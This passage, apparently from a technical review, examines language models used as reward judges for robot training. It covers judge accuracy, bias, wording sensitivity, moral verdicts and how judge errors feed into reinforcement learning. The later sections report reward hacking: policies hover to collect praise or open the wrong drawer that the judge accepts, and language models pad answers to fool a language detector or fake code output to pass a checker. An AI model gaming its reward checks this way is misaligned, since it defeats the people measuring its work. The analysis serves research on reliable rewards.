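RoboReward, Robometer and Large Reward Models all report that their training improved on general models. Navasardyan and colleagues, however, found that all five specialists scored below the general models they started from. Their tests did not include Robometer or Large Reward Models, so only RoboReward allows a direct comparison.

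| Specialist | After training | Starting model | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 | −0.002 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 | −0.003 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 | −0.040 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.619 | 0.675 | −0.057 |
| ViFailback-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 | −0.088 |

These differences are more informative than the gap between the specialists and Gemini 3 Flash, because each row compares models of the same size and origin. Guardian and FailSense are about as accurate as their starting models, but the other three lost accuracy.

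Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of data. Guardian beat its starting model by 0.16 and 0.29 on the two sources its developers had released, but did worse than that model on the other eleven, scoring 0.596 against 0.639. RoboReward-8B shows a weaker version of this pattern. It averaged 0.700 on FailBench's samples from RoboRewardBench and RoboArena, where its starting model averaged 0.695, but it fell behind on the other eleven sources, with 0.604 against 0.672. RoboReward learned from videos, and two of those eleven sources provide only start and end frames, but leaving them out barely changes the gap. *RoboJev*'s training likewise helped on its own robot arm but brought no detectable gain in unfamiliar laboratories.

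An experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests why the gains transfer poorly. They trained RoboReward 4B without the artificial failures, using only RoboArena attempts and successful demonstrations. Its overall error rose from 0.845 to 1.450, but on RoboArena it stayed about the same, at 0.797 compared with 0.806. The artificial failures therefore helped only on the part of the test built with the same methods of relabelling and cutting. Lee and colleagues conclude that these failures provide necessary variety, but their experiment doesn't test natural failures on other robots, as FailBench does, so it can't show whether the artificial ones help there too.

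The result also depends on the metric, because a judge's scores can improve without changing its verdicts. FailBench includes 100 examples from RoboRewardBench, with a score of 5 counted as success and 2 or 3 as failure. RoboReward-8B and its starting model both reached 0.71 on these, although the trained model had a much lower average error on the full RoboRewardBench. Suppose the drawer opens halfway and the right score is 3. If training changes the judge's score from 1 to 3, its error falls from 2 to 0, but both scores mean failure. Large Reward Models fit this explanation, since their progress estimates improved while their accuracy on completion hardly changed. With only 100 examples, though, the FailBench comparison could miss a real difference of several points.

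Class imbalance explains another published result. RoboFAC-7B's developers reported 80.6% accuracy on real-robot recordings, but 960 of those 1,204 attempts were failures, so a judge that always answered "failure" would have scored 79.7%. On a balanced sample of the same data, the model recognised all 30 failures and only 2 of the 30 successes, which gives

balanced accuracy = ½ (30/30 + 2/30) = 0.53

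Applying the same two rates to the original mix gives 81.1%, close to the published figure. Rejecting nearly everything had raised the model's score on the original test, and the model had not got worse since.

The data and the metric together account for most of the conflict. Training a judge on robot attempts can make it better at judging similar attempts, or at giving partial credit, without making it better at recognising success in general. An engineer who has labelled attempts from the robot being judged has reason to try this training. For an unfamiliar robot, the stronger general models are the safer starting point.

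### A judge that leans towards failure

Wu and Gao (2026), in *OSCAR*, found that GPT-5 had the opposite bias to Gemma. They built a model that generates videos of what a robot's actions would look like, and used GPT-5 to judge whether the robot succeeded. To check GPT-5's verdicts, they had it judge 100 real RoboArena videos, 50 that people had labelled as successes and 50 as failures.

| True outcome | GPT-5: success | GPT-5: failure |
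| --- | --- | --- |
| Success (50) | 33 | 17 |
| Failure (50) | 5 | 45 |

GPT-5 was right on 78 videos. It recognised 90% of the failures (its specificity) and 66% of the successes (its recall). Its balanced accuracy of 0.78 is about the same as Gemini 3 Flash's mean in FailBench, but three quarters of its errors were missed successes.

The prompt may explain part of this. It allowed a verdict of success "only if the task is fully completed as described" and asked separately for a partial score from 0 to 100, so the judge could give credit for progress without calling the attempt a success. The model and the recordings also differed from those in the study of Gemma, so the cause is unclear. The same judge can also make different kinds of errors on different recordings. RoboReward-8B accepted all 30 of the staged household failures, but most of its errors across FailBench were probably rejected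 successes, judging by how many it shared with RoboFAC-7B.

Wu and Gao describe GPT-5 as under-reporting success. Whether it does so depends on how often the policy succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the judge reports on average

reported rate = 0.66p + 0.10(1 − p)

When the true success rate is 50%, the judge reports 38%. When it is 10%, the judge reports 15.6%, because there are many more failures to mistake for successes. The true and reported rates are equal at about 23%, and below that the judge overstates success. If such a judge supplied the reward for a policy that succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts, about 9 of every 16 rewards would go to failures, even though the judge is more likely to mistake a success for a failure than the reverse.

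### Rewording the instruction

A judge should give the same attempt the same verdict whether the instruction is "open the middle drawer" or "pull the middle drawer open". Jeung, Yoon and colleagues tested this in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), using 2,390 real-robot attempts with known progress and 21,673 paraphrases of their instructions, about nine per attempt. They changed individual words, sentence structure, or how the instruction expressed the action and its goal, and verified that the meaning stayed the same.

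Rewording the instruction could change the progress score substantially and even change the verdict from failure to success. The problem was widespread among commercial and open models and grew as the wording moved further from the original. Using larger models or explicit reasoning did not reliably reduce it. Judges trained specifically to reward robot attempts were considerably more stable. FailBench could not detect this advantage of specialist training because it tests each attempt with only one instruction.

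A judge can give stable verdicts and still be wrong. RoboFAC-7B would probably do well on a paraphrase test because it gives nearly every attempt the same verdict. Such a test therefore also has to measure the judge's error against the known outcomes.

Other judges have similar weaknesses. *GridWM-Judge* describes vision-language models that judge software agents' attempts and change their verdicts in response to harmless differences in wording, the order of the evidence or the way the scene is drawn. *reWordBench* (2025) found that changing only the format of answers to maths problems could reduce a text reward model's ranking accuracy from above 95% to 73%. Training the model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase made its scores more stable, even under kinds of change it had not seen in training. This training might also work for robot instructions, but these results come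 from text.

### Asking the same question again

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same query. Setting the temperature to zero makes a model choose its most probable token each time, which should give identical outputs. Ayyagari tested this by asking four models to judge the same chatbot answers ten times at temperature zero through one cloud service.

On one benchmark, verdicts changed between runs 0.13% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.9% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The highest rate for any judge on any benchmark was 9.7%. Gemini's changes were concentrated in close cases. In the comparisons where its verdict ever changed, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Given the overall rate of 4.9%, this implies that about one comparison in eight was unstable. Ayyagari did not isolate the cause, but one suspected source is that servers process many users' requests together,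 and the grouping can slightly alter the arithmetic.

These small changes mostly cancelled out in Gemini's overall rankings. The same models led in all ten runs, and every model stayed on the same side of the baseline. Switching judges had a larger effect: of 15 expected results between pairs of models, 12 held in every Gemini run, but only 8 held with every judge used to test them. Repeating a query to one judge would show that judge's instability but not its disagreement with other judges.

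There is less evidence for robots. Navasardyan and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma a second time on the uncropped recordings as a baseline for the cropping experiment, with settings that made the output as repeatable as possible. Gemini's mean stayed at 0.77, but it recognised 17 of the 30 staged household failures instead of 12. Gemma's balanced accuracy on 100 RoboArena attempts rose from 0.70 to 0.80. The settings may have differed between the two runs, so randomness may not explain all of the change. Even so, these results show that a score on one small source can't be trusted to within a few points.

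### Random noise and bias

Random noise changes from one query to the next, so averaging reduces it. Bias pushes the verdict in the same direction every time, so averaging leaves it in place. Suppose a judge answers "yes" to a given attempt with probability q, independently each time. The average of k answers, with "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, has

mean = q and variance = q(1 − q)/k

More queries bring the average closer to q, but q may be far from the right answer. The table shows three failed attempts to open the middle drawer, with invented probabilities. The last column gives the chance that at least three of five answers are "yes".

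| Failed attempt | Chance of "yes" per query | Chance that the majority says "yes" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The drawer stays shut | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| The drawer opens almost far enough | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The upper drawer opens instead | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Voting nearly eliminates the error in the first case and makes it almost certain in the last. All three attempts should earn 0, but this vote would give a policy almost full reward for opening the upper drawer.

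Paraphrasing can produce either kind of error. If the engineer uses one wording throughout training, any error that wording causes affects every attempt in the same way, and repeating the query won't help. Averaging each attempt's scores over several wordings reduces the part of the error that varies with wording. Errors that occur with every wording, such as failing to notice which drawer moved, remain.

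Combining models can help only where they make different mistakes. Navasardyan and colleagues took a majority vote of their three strongest judges and got a balanced accuracy of 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best judge alone. If the three judges' errors had been independent, the vote should have reached about 0.83. On the assembly tasks it reached only 0.55. Excluding the two judges that nearly always answer "failure", the other eleven were all wrong on the same 59 attempts, so no vote among them could have corrected those.

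## Using verdicts on social and moral conduct

Suppose the robot opens the middle drawer by the required 54 mm, but a person beside the cabinet has to step back to avoid the arm. Sensors and simulator state can show whether the drawer is open, but not whether the robot behaved considerately. A builder can use the language model to judge this, but can only check its verdict against what people would say, and people disagree.

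### Agreement with people as the measure

If 6 of 10 people call the arm's movement acceptable and 4 call it rude, scoring a judge against the majority gives full marks for "acceptable" and none for "rude". The answer "acceptable" agrees with a randomly chosen person only 60% of the time, and no other answer would do better.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) deals with tasks in which more than one rating can be correct. The usual way to choose a judge is to merge people's ratings into one "gold" label per item and pick the judge that matches those labels best. The judge picked this way performed 34% worse than the one picked by a method that allowed for several correct ratings. Judging robot conduct is often such a task. *MAction-SocialNav* (2025), which trains a vision-language model to guide robots among people, is based on the premise that several actions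 can be equally acceptable in one scene. For instance, a robot that meets someone in a corridor might either wait or pass on the left.

### An early test in three grid worlds

Wang (2024), in *Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent*, used a language model's social and moral judgements directly as rewards. The agent moved around a 10-by-10 grid, where it had to pick up a key and reach an exit. Some cells held items, each tied to a fixed event such as "breaking a vase". When the agent encountered an item, the program prompted GPT-3.5 to act as "a socially and morally aware person" and rate the event from −10 to 10, then used the rating as the reward. The agent also received a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and a small penalty to discourage wandering.

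The ratings also made the agent cautious while it was learning. Before each move, the program queried the language model about items in the neighbouring cells. If an item's rating n was negative, the agent avoided the item with probability |n|/10. GPT-3.5 rated breaking a vase at −3, so the agent avoided vases 30% of the time even before it had learned anything.

In the first world, a vase stood on the shortest path. The agent trained on GPT-3.5's rewards never hit it in testing, while an ordinary agent hit it in 215 of 300 test episodes. The ordinary agent had no reason to go around, because hitting the vase did not affect its reward. A hand-written penalty of −3 would probably have worked just as well.

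The second world offered two routes to the goal, one through ten vases and one that required killing a person. GPT-3.5 rated killing a person at −10, the bottom of the scale. The ten vases totalled −30, so the route that killed the person had the higher total reward. The reward for reaching the goal was 100, so if the only route led through nine people, the agent would still gain a net reward of 10 by killing them all.

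To fix this, Wang showed GPT-3.5 the items from two past attempts and asked which outcome was better. It chose the broken vases, and the program slightly raised the value of every action in the preferred attempt. By the end, the agent had avoided the person in ten test episodes in a row. But Wang also says the agent took the vase route in almost every early attempt, which would have left little to correct. The failure of the summed ratings is the more useful result. Each rating was defensible on its own, but because the scale stops at −10, four broken vases scored worse than a person's death.

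The third world tested the effect of context. When the setting in the prompt was public, the agent learned to avoid showering and changing clothes but still ate a hamburger. When the setting was private, it did all three. The researcher had written the setting into the prompt, so the agent did not have to work out where it was.

To check the ratings, Wang asked 15 people to rate the five events used in the experiments. GPT-3.5's rating equalled their average or fell within the spread of their answers for every event except eating in public. For that event, GPT-3.5 rated eating in a restaurant, while some people had imagined public transport. The test is lenient because a rating falls within the spread more easily when people disagree more. Five events are far too few to estimate an error rate, and none involved a robot or an image.

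### What happens if someone swaps the judge

Pires and colleagues gave their 21 models 43,200 short stories about helping or refusing to help. Each story also stated the judge's earlier opinion of the person in need, "good" or "bad". When that opinion was "good", nearly all the models called helping good and refusing bad. The exception was Llama 2 7B, which called almost everyone good.

When the person in need was bad, the models disagreed. The table shows how often six of them called the potential helper "good". If "good" earned a reward of 1 and "bad" a reward of 0, these shares would also be the average rewards.

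| Judge | Helps a "bad" person | Refuses a "bad" person | Advantage of helping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 1.00 | 0.03 | +0.97 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.96 | 0.14 | +0.82 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.00 | 0.62 | +0.38 |
| Grok 2 | 0.72 | 0.51 | +0.22 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.62 | 0.70 | −0.08 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.27 | 0.83 | −0.56 |

A robot trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku's verdicts would learn to help such a person. If the builder switched to Llama 3.3 70B and changed nothing else, the robot would learn to refuse. Even switching between two Claude models would cut the advantage of helping by more than half. The stories are about people, so the exact figures may not carry over to robots. However, such a switch would raise no error message, and the parser's output would look normal.

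Irrelevant details also affected the verdicts. Changing only the two people's names, and so their apparent gender or region, shifted the models' average judgements by up to almost 10%. On average, the models were more lenient towards a woman who refused to help a man than towards a man who refused to help a woman.

Even for someone who cares only about cooperation, the best judge depends on the society. Pires and colleagues simulated populations that adopted each model's judgements. Llama 3.3 70B's norm produced the most cooperation when everyone shared the same opinion of each person, and almost none when opinions were private.

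### Whom a robot should help first

In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) tested whether models adjust such judgements to the country where a robot works. They wrote nine scenarios in which a robot must choose which side to help first. In one, a therapy robot has time for either a chief executive or a homeless patient. Others set a larger group against a smaller one, or a younger person against an older one.

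Four models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite) answered in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico. The models made 57,600 decisions in total, using four prompt styles and 100 repetitions.

The benchmark was the Moral Machine Experiment, in which people around the world made about 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car should spare. People in all four countries tend to favour the larger group, the younger person and the person of higher status, but to different degrees. The preference for saving more people is much stronger in the United States than in Japan, for instance. A model that reflected this difference would choose the larger group more often in the American version of a scenario than in the Japanese one.

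Ng and Kasneci compared every pair of countries in this way and calculated

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the reverse order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means that the model always follows the human ordering, and 0 means that it has no net tendency to follow it. Over 864 comparisons, τ was 0.086. Mistral Large reached 0.315, while the other three models were between −0.051 and 0.069. These values are low partly because the models' answers often didn't vary by country. GPT-4o's answers showed no such variation in about half of its results. Answers both followed the ordering and leaned the same way as the population in about 31% of the results in English and 32% in Spanish, but only 19% in Chinese and 17% in Japanese.

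The verdicts again varied greatly between models. In the American status scenarios, DeepSeek R1 put the higher-status person first 3% of the time and Gemini 90% of the time.

Naming the country in the prompt did not improve τ, and also asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to −0.079. Adding examples of how people in that country tend to choose raised it to 0.319. The examples partly revealed the answer, but Ng and Kasneci argue that copying can't explain the whole effect because the effect was so uneven. In the scenarios about group size, the examples made the models follow the human ordering less often.

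The study audits decisions and trains no policy, so it can't show what a robot would learn from these models. It also assumes that preferences about fatal car crashes keep their order when the question is whom to help first. Each combination of dilemma and setting had only one scenario, and the larger, younger or higher-status side was always option A. Ng and Kasneci say that there is no universal ground truth for a culturally calibrated robot and use the human data as a description, not a target, so a low τ shouldn't be read as an error rate. For example, a builder might decide that a robot should ignore status everywhere, even though people in all four countries favour higher-status people to some degree.

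### A usable first approximation or a hidden choice

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for using a language model to judge social conduct. In the study, 555 Americans each rated 50 of 555 combinations of behaviour and situation, such as laughing at a job interview, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). GPT-4.5 predicted the average rating for every combination. Its predictions were off by 0.68 points on average, and every participant's own ratings were further from the average than that. Three other models each came closer than at least 96% of participants.

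No engineer could write a rule for each of those combinations, let alone for everything a household robot might do. A language model that already covers most of them is a reasonable starting point.

The comparison favors the models, because they were asked to predict the average while the participants gave their own opinions. An average also hides disagreement, since a 4.5 can mean that everyone is lukewarm or that half the people chose 0 and half chose 9. The models also shared some mistakes. Three of the four rated reading in church as much less appropriate than people did, perhaps because they did not account for hymn books and scripture. Strimling and colleagues tested only American norms.

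Norms for people may not transfer to robots, either. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?*, repeated three studies with language models in place of the participants. GPT-4's answers correlated strongly with people's on how a robot should communicate, for example after a mistake (0.82), and on how desirable, intentional and surprising a behaviour was (0.83). But no model's answers correlated strongly with people's on how judgements change when a robot rather than a human does the same thing. The models also tended to rate behaviour as more desirable than people did, so a reward based on their ratings would be too lenient.

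Even if the verdicts are accurate, training on one judge fixes one set of norms in the policy, and the people who live with the robot can't see who chose those norms or how. A single sentence in the prompt can change them. When Pires and colleagues told Gemini 1.5 Pro that its opinion could affect whether others help and that the goal was to maximise cooperation, its slight preference for refusing to help a "bad" person (−0.08) became a clear preference for helping (+0.43). Someone editing that prompt might think they were only changing the wording. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) proposed training agents to divide their confidence among several ethical theories, which curbs the extremes of any one theory. But someone still has to decide how to trade off rewards that have no common scale.

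Both positions fit the evidence because they concern different cases. Models predict the average human judgment well and agree with each other when the answer is fairly obvious, as when someone refuses to help a good person. They disagree about contested conduct, where choosing a judge or prompt amounts to choosing a norm. A language model's verdicts are therefore a usable first approximation in the obvious cases but have no special authority in the contested ones.

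### What a builder can do

A builder can start by writing down the standard the model should apply. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) put lists of rules for robots, called constitutions, into the prompt and asked the model whether an instruction violated the rules instead of whether it was undesirable. Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers matched human labels 83.6% of the time without rules and 87.7% of the time with the set of 128 rules that did best overall. However, one set of 32 rules lowered agreement to 79.1%.

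Rules therefore add little accuracy when the model's own judgement is already decent, but they have a larger effect on whose standard the model applies. Sermanet and colleagues also told the model to swap good and bad but to keep following any rules it had. Agreement fell to 33.6% without rules and stayed at 80.9% with the 128 rules. Those rules total about 300,000 characters, which few people would read. A shorter set of 128 rules, about 17,000 characters long, did nearly as well (83.9% normally and 79.6% with the swap).

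Written rules also expose disagreements. Given a rule to avoid harming living things, the model flagged cutting an egg as a violation. Sermanet and colleagues do not count this as an error, because people disagree about it too. They do not advocate a universal constitution, and they expect people to amend the rules for their own setting.

The next step is to measure the judge's agreement with human judgements, which builders sometimes skip. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) trained language-model agents on scores from 0 to 4 that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave their moral reasoning. The paper acknowledges that nobody had validated this judge against human moral judgements. Checking that a judge is consistent is not a substitute, because consistency can improve without any improvement in moral judgement. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) showed this with a model that learned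 from its own verdicts on its moral arguments.

A single agreement rate can hide low agreement within one group. If 80 of 100 raters are younger adults who agree with the judge 90% of the time, and 20 are older adults who agree 40% of the time, the overall rate is 80%. For a robot in a care home, the older adults' 40% matters more. The builder should report each group's agreement with the judge separately, along with how often its members agree with one another. Separating clear cases from disputed ones also helps. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found, on software tasks, that merging the labels of raters who disagree often makes a judge appear to match or surpass people.

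Disputed cases should then stay out of the reward. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) similarly discarded examples on which annotators reached no consensus when they trained classifiers to detect killing, deception and other conduct in text games. They used the classifiers only after the agent was trained, to adjust its choices, and the agent's owner can change the classifiers' weight for each kind of conduct. Giving the classifiers half the weight in the agent's choices cut ethical violations by 38%, to about the level of an agent that acts at random, but also cut the game score by almost half.

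A builder of the drawer robot could show each recorded attempt to ten people and use the judge's social verdict only for the kinds of conduct on which at least eight agree. For conduct on which fewer agree, the robot would receive only the reward for opening the drawer. But then the task reward alone determines which of these behaviors the robot learns. If reaching across a person opens the drawer sooner, and faster attempts earn more reward, the policy will learn to reach across. Where this matters, the builder has to choose a rule and add it to the written standard, or have the robot ask the person first.

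## Feeding the score into training

The learning algorithm adds up the rewards from each attempt. A verdict's effect on the policy therefore depends on the size of its reward, the number of verdicts in the attempt and the other rewards in the sum. Even if every verdict is correct, the robot can learn a bad policy when the rewards for favorable verdicts add up to more than the reward for reaching the goal.

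### When praise outweighs the goal

Lafite-RL collects a verdict from the language model every four steps, so a 100-step attempt can earn at most 25 points from good verdicts, far less than the 100 points Chu and colleagues give for reaching the goal. A robot arm that gets 25 bad verdicts but pushes the button on the last step still earns 75 points, so good verdicts alone can never outscore reaching the goal.

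Suppose the goal paid only 10. An arm that pushes the button at step 50 collects at most 12 good verdicts on the way, so it earns

12 + 10 = 22

An arm that hovers near the button and gets a good verdict every time still earns a total reward of 25. Finishing ends the attempt, so the arm loses the 13 verdicts it could have collected afterwards. Discounting narrows the gap because it reduces the value of later verdicts. With a discount factor of 0.99, hovering earns about 15.5 and finishing about 15.4.

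The language model judges only some of the arm's movement. If each description covers just the latest of the four steps, an arm could get good verdicts by approaching the button on the judged step and backing away during the other three. If the model judged every step accurately, an arm that hovered back and forth should get as many bad verdicts as good ones.

This problem predates language models. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles (Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe a robot footballer that earns an extra reward each time it gets the ball, and these rewards can add up to more than the reward for scoring. The slides suggest balancing the two rewards by hand but call this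 tricky in practice.

### Paying for changes in progress

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. The method is potential-based shaping. The engineer chooses a potential Φ, which is any function that gives each state a number, and adds this reward for moving from state s to state s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

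Over an attempt of T steps, each potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the discounted total is

γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

If the engineer sets the potential to zero at the end of every attempt, the total extra reward is −Φ(first state). The policy can't change that number, so taking a detour can't increase the extra reward.

Suppose the potential rises from 0 to 10 as the drawer opens to 54 mm, and there is no discounting. Pulling the drawer out to 27 mm adds 5 to the reward, and letting it slide shut subtracts 5, so the arm gets no net reward from repeating the cycle. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal, unless the engineer knows more about the task.

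The formula needs a rating of a state, so it works with a completion percentage but not with "good move", which rates a movement. The system can use the percentage as the potential and reward the policy for the change from one query to the next. Errors in the middle of the attempt then cancel. If the judge rates a half-open drawer at 90% and corrects this to 50% at the next query, the policy loses the excess reward it gained.

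This protection works only when the shaping reward is added to a trustworthy reward. If the verdicts are the only reward and the potential ends at zero, every policy earns the same total, so the robot has nothing to learn from. If the engineer keeps the final potential instead, the total depends on the judge's last score, including any error in it. Shaping would therefore suit Lafite-RL, whose simulator detects success, better than a robot in a real kitchen with no such signal.

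Potential-based shaping may also bring only a modest practical gain. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) compared it with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found that it sped up learning only marginally. Its main advantage was that training was much less sensitive to the scale of the added rewards.

### Motif's count and cut-off

Motif, the system that rewards a NetHack player for the game messages it encounters, deals with repeated praise more directly. Klissarov and colleagues start with the learned reward r for a message and pay

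r / Nᵝ if r ≥ ε, and 0 otherwise

N is how often the message has appeared in the current game, β controls how fast the reward shrinks and ε is the cut-off.

With β = 1, a message worth 1 adds 1 to the reward the first time, 1/2 the second time and 1/3 the third. Applied to the hovering arm, this rule would cut the reward for 25 good verdicts from 25 to 3.8. An arm that finishes at step 50 would receive 3.1 for its verdicts and 10 for the goal. But the rule has no guarantee like that of Ng and colleagues, and it penalizes repetition that a task requires, such as screwing in a bolt one turn at a time.

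The cut-off reduces noise from the judge's mistakes but also discards information. Many of the lowest-rated messages described things a player should avoid, such as kicking a pet kitten. With the cut-off, these events earn 0, the same as an uninformative message, instead of a lower reward.

### Tied scores

Some algorithms use only the differences between rewards. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, runs the policy several times on the same task and gives each attempt an advantage:

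advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt in the group has the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that group.

This happens often when success is rare. If the drawer policy succeeds in 5% of its attempts, there is a 66% chance that all eight attempts in a group fail (0.95⁸). A perfect yes-or-no judge then gives all eight a 0, even if one of them left the drawer half open. A judge with more levels could score that attempt higher than the rest.

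A score with more levels can also turn noise into a training signal. If one attempt out of eight gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, its advantage is 2.65 and theirs is −0.38. The advantages are practically the same if that attempt gets only 0.01, because the formula divides by the standard deviation. So if a judge happens to rate one of eight equally bad attempts slightly higher, training pushes the policy towards that attempt as strongly as it would towards a single real success.

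Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested both kinds of verdict by training language models to answer medical and scientific questions. They did not train robots. A judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, either with "true" or "false" or with a rating from 0 to 10, and GRPO compared eight answers to each question. Ratings gave the higher average score in 10 of the 16 comparisons, which covered two trained models, two judges and four tests.

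That result alone is weak evidence, since ratings would do at least this well 23% of the time if all 16 comparisons were coin flips. The split between the judges is more informative. Ratings won 7 of 8 comparisons with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, and 3 of 8 with the weaker one, Qwen2.5-3B. Many of the differences were no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

Ratings plausibly had the advantage because they produced fewer ties. They reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight combinations of model, judge and subject, and the share of groups in which every score was the same in seven. GPT-OSS-20B's ratings usually trained the better policy even though they agreed less often than its true-or-false verdicts with reference labels from three stronger models. This fits an earlier finding by Lee and colleagues that learned progress scores trained simulated robot arms faster than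 a learned success verdict did.

Asking the judge for its verdict before its explanation gave the best or joint-best policy in 12 of 16 settings. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that a weak judge that explains first may write a mistaken explanation and then base its verdict on it.

### Errors at a constant rate

Suppose the judge gives one verdict per attempt, "yes" pays 1 and "no" pays 0. Let r be 1 for a real success and 0 for a failure. The judge accepts a failure with probability a and rejects a success with probability b, whatever the attempt looks like. A failure then earns a on average and a success earns 1 − b, so

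expected reward = a(1 − r) + (1 − b)r = a + (1 − a − b)r

Suppose the reward is 1 when the language model judges an attempt successful and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that, for every policy, the model marks a fraction a of failures as successes and a fraction b of successes as failures. A policy with success rate p then gets an average reward of a + (1 − a − b)p. If a + b is below 1, policies that succeed more often get a higher average reward. If a + b equals 1, every policy gets the same average reward, and if it is above 1, training favours policies that fail more often.

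The GPT-5 judge that Wu and Gao tested accepted 10% of failures (a = 0.10) and rejected 34% of successes (b = 0.34). A policy that succeeds 20% of the time therefore gets an average reward of 0.212, and one that succeeds 40% of the time gets 0.324. The difference is 56% of what it would be with a perfect judge, but the better policy still gets the higher reward.

The argument holds only if every attempt gets the same number of verdicts. In a system like Lafite-RL, an attempt that never reaches the goal gets more verdicts than one that finishes early. If the judge rates useless movements as good more often than as bad, these errors reward the arm for prolonging the attempt.

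Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extended the analysis to GRPO. They found that the speed of learning is proportional to

(1 − a − b) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Below the limit of a + b = 1, errors slow training but leave its final result unchanged. With GPT-5's error rates and a policy that succeeds 5% of the time, the formula gives 37% of the speed with a perfect judge. At a success rate of 50%, it gives 58%, and at 95% it gives 25%. Constant errors thus slow training most when nearly all attempts fail or nearly all succeed.

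Rad and colleagues checked the limit by training a language model to write Python programs while they corrupted the rewards at chosen rates. The model's accuracy rose when the corruption was below the limit and fell when it was above. The theory also assumes that the policy sometimes succeeds. If it never opens the drawer, training has no successes to reinforce, however good the judge is.

### When few attempts succeed

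Suppose the drawer policy makes 1,000 attempts and 5% succeed. With GPT-5's error rates, the judge rewards 33 of the 50 successes and 95 of the 950 failures. The share of real successes among the rewarded attempts is

33 / (33 + 95) = 26%

Nearly three quarters of the rewards go to failures, although the judge rejects nine failures out of ten. Recognising every success would raise the share of rewards going to successes only to 34%. Lowering the false-positive rate from 10% to 3.5% instead would raise that share to about half.

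*GroundedDream* (2026) shows how much the success rate matters. It trains robot policies in imagined videos, with rewards from a trained video classifier instead of a language model's answer. On 500 simulated attempts with known outcomes, the classifier accepted 268 of 276 successes and 24 of 224 failures. Its false-positive rate was 11%, about the same as GPT-5's, but 92% of the attempts it accepted were real successes because 55% of all the attempts had succeeded. Most of the difference from GPT-5's result comes from this success rate. With the same mix of successes and failures, GPT-5's error rates would give 89%.

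Training can still work when only 26% of the rewarded attempts are real successes. Suppose a policy starts with a 5% success rate and learns in rounds by copying its rewarded attempts. If the language model rewards 66% of successes and 10% of failures, each round multiplies the ratio of successes to failures by 6.6, so the success rate rises to 26%, 70% and then 94%. The policy recovers because, with constant error rates, no type of failure is rewarded more often than any other.

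### When errors depend on the behaviour

Now suppose that 1 of the first 100 attempts opens the upper drawer instead of the middle one, and that the judge accepts this kind of failure 90% of the time. It still accepts 10% of the attempts that move neither drawer and 66% of the real successes. The table shows the results of the same copying procedure.

| Round | Middle drawer opened | Upper drawer opened | Neither | Average reward |
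| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 5% | 1% | 94% | 0.14 |
| 1 | 24% | 7% | 69% | 0.29 |
| 3 | 64% | 32% | 4% | 0.71 |
| 6 | 44% | 56% | under 1% | 0.79 |
| 10 | 18% | 82% | under 1% | 0.86 |

The average reward rises throughout, but the real success rate peaks in the third round and then falls. An engineer who measured the judge before training would have found a false-positive rate of 11% and a total error, a + b, of 0.45, well below 1. By the sixth round, almost all the failures are of the kind the judge accepts, and the total is about 1.24. The total rises because the policy produces a different mix of attempts for the same judge to score.

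Training favours the upper drawer here partly because of false negatives. The average reward is 0.90 for the upper drawer and 0.66 for the middle drawer, where the judge misses a third of the successes. If the judge recognised 95% of them, the middle drawer would have the higher average reward and training would eventually favour it.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of such errors. They trained two language models to add and subtract decimal numbers, and deliberately added mistakes to an otherwise accurate checker.

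- Random errors slowed training but hardly affected the final accuracy.
- Rejecting correct answers written in English caused a longer delay. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive words that fooled the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.
- Accepting answers that were merely close made accuracy level off too low. By about step 50, the checker accepted nearly every wrong answer, so almost all rewards were equal.
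- Accepting any answer that contained a chosen word had different effects for different words. With "Certainly", the models kept most of their correct reasoning and accuracy levelled off. With "python", accuracy fell almost to zero, because the models wrote what looked like code and its output, with an arbitrary number as the result.

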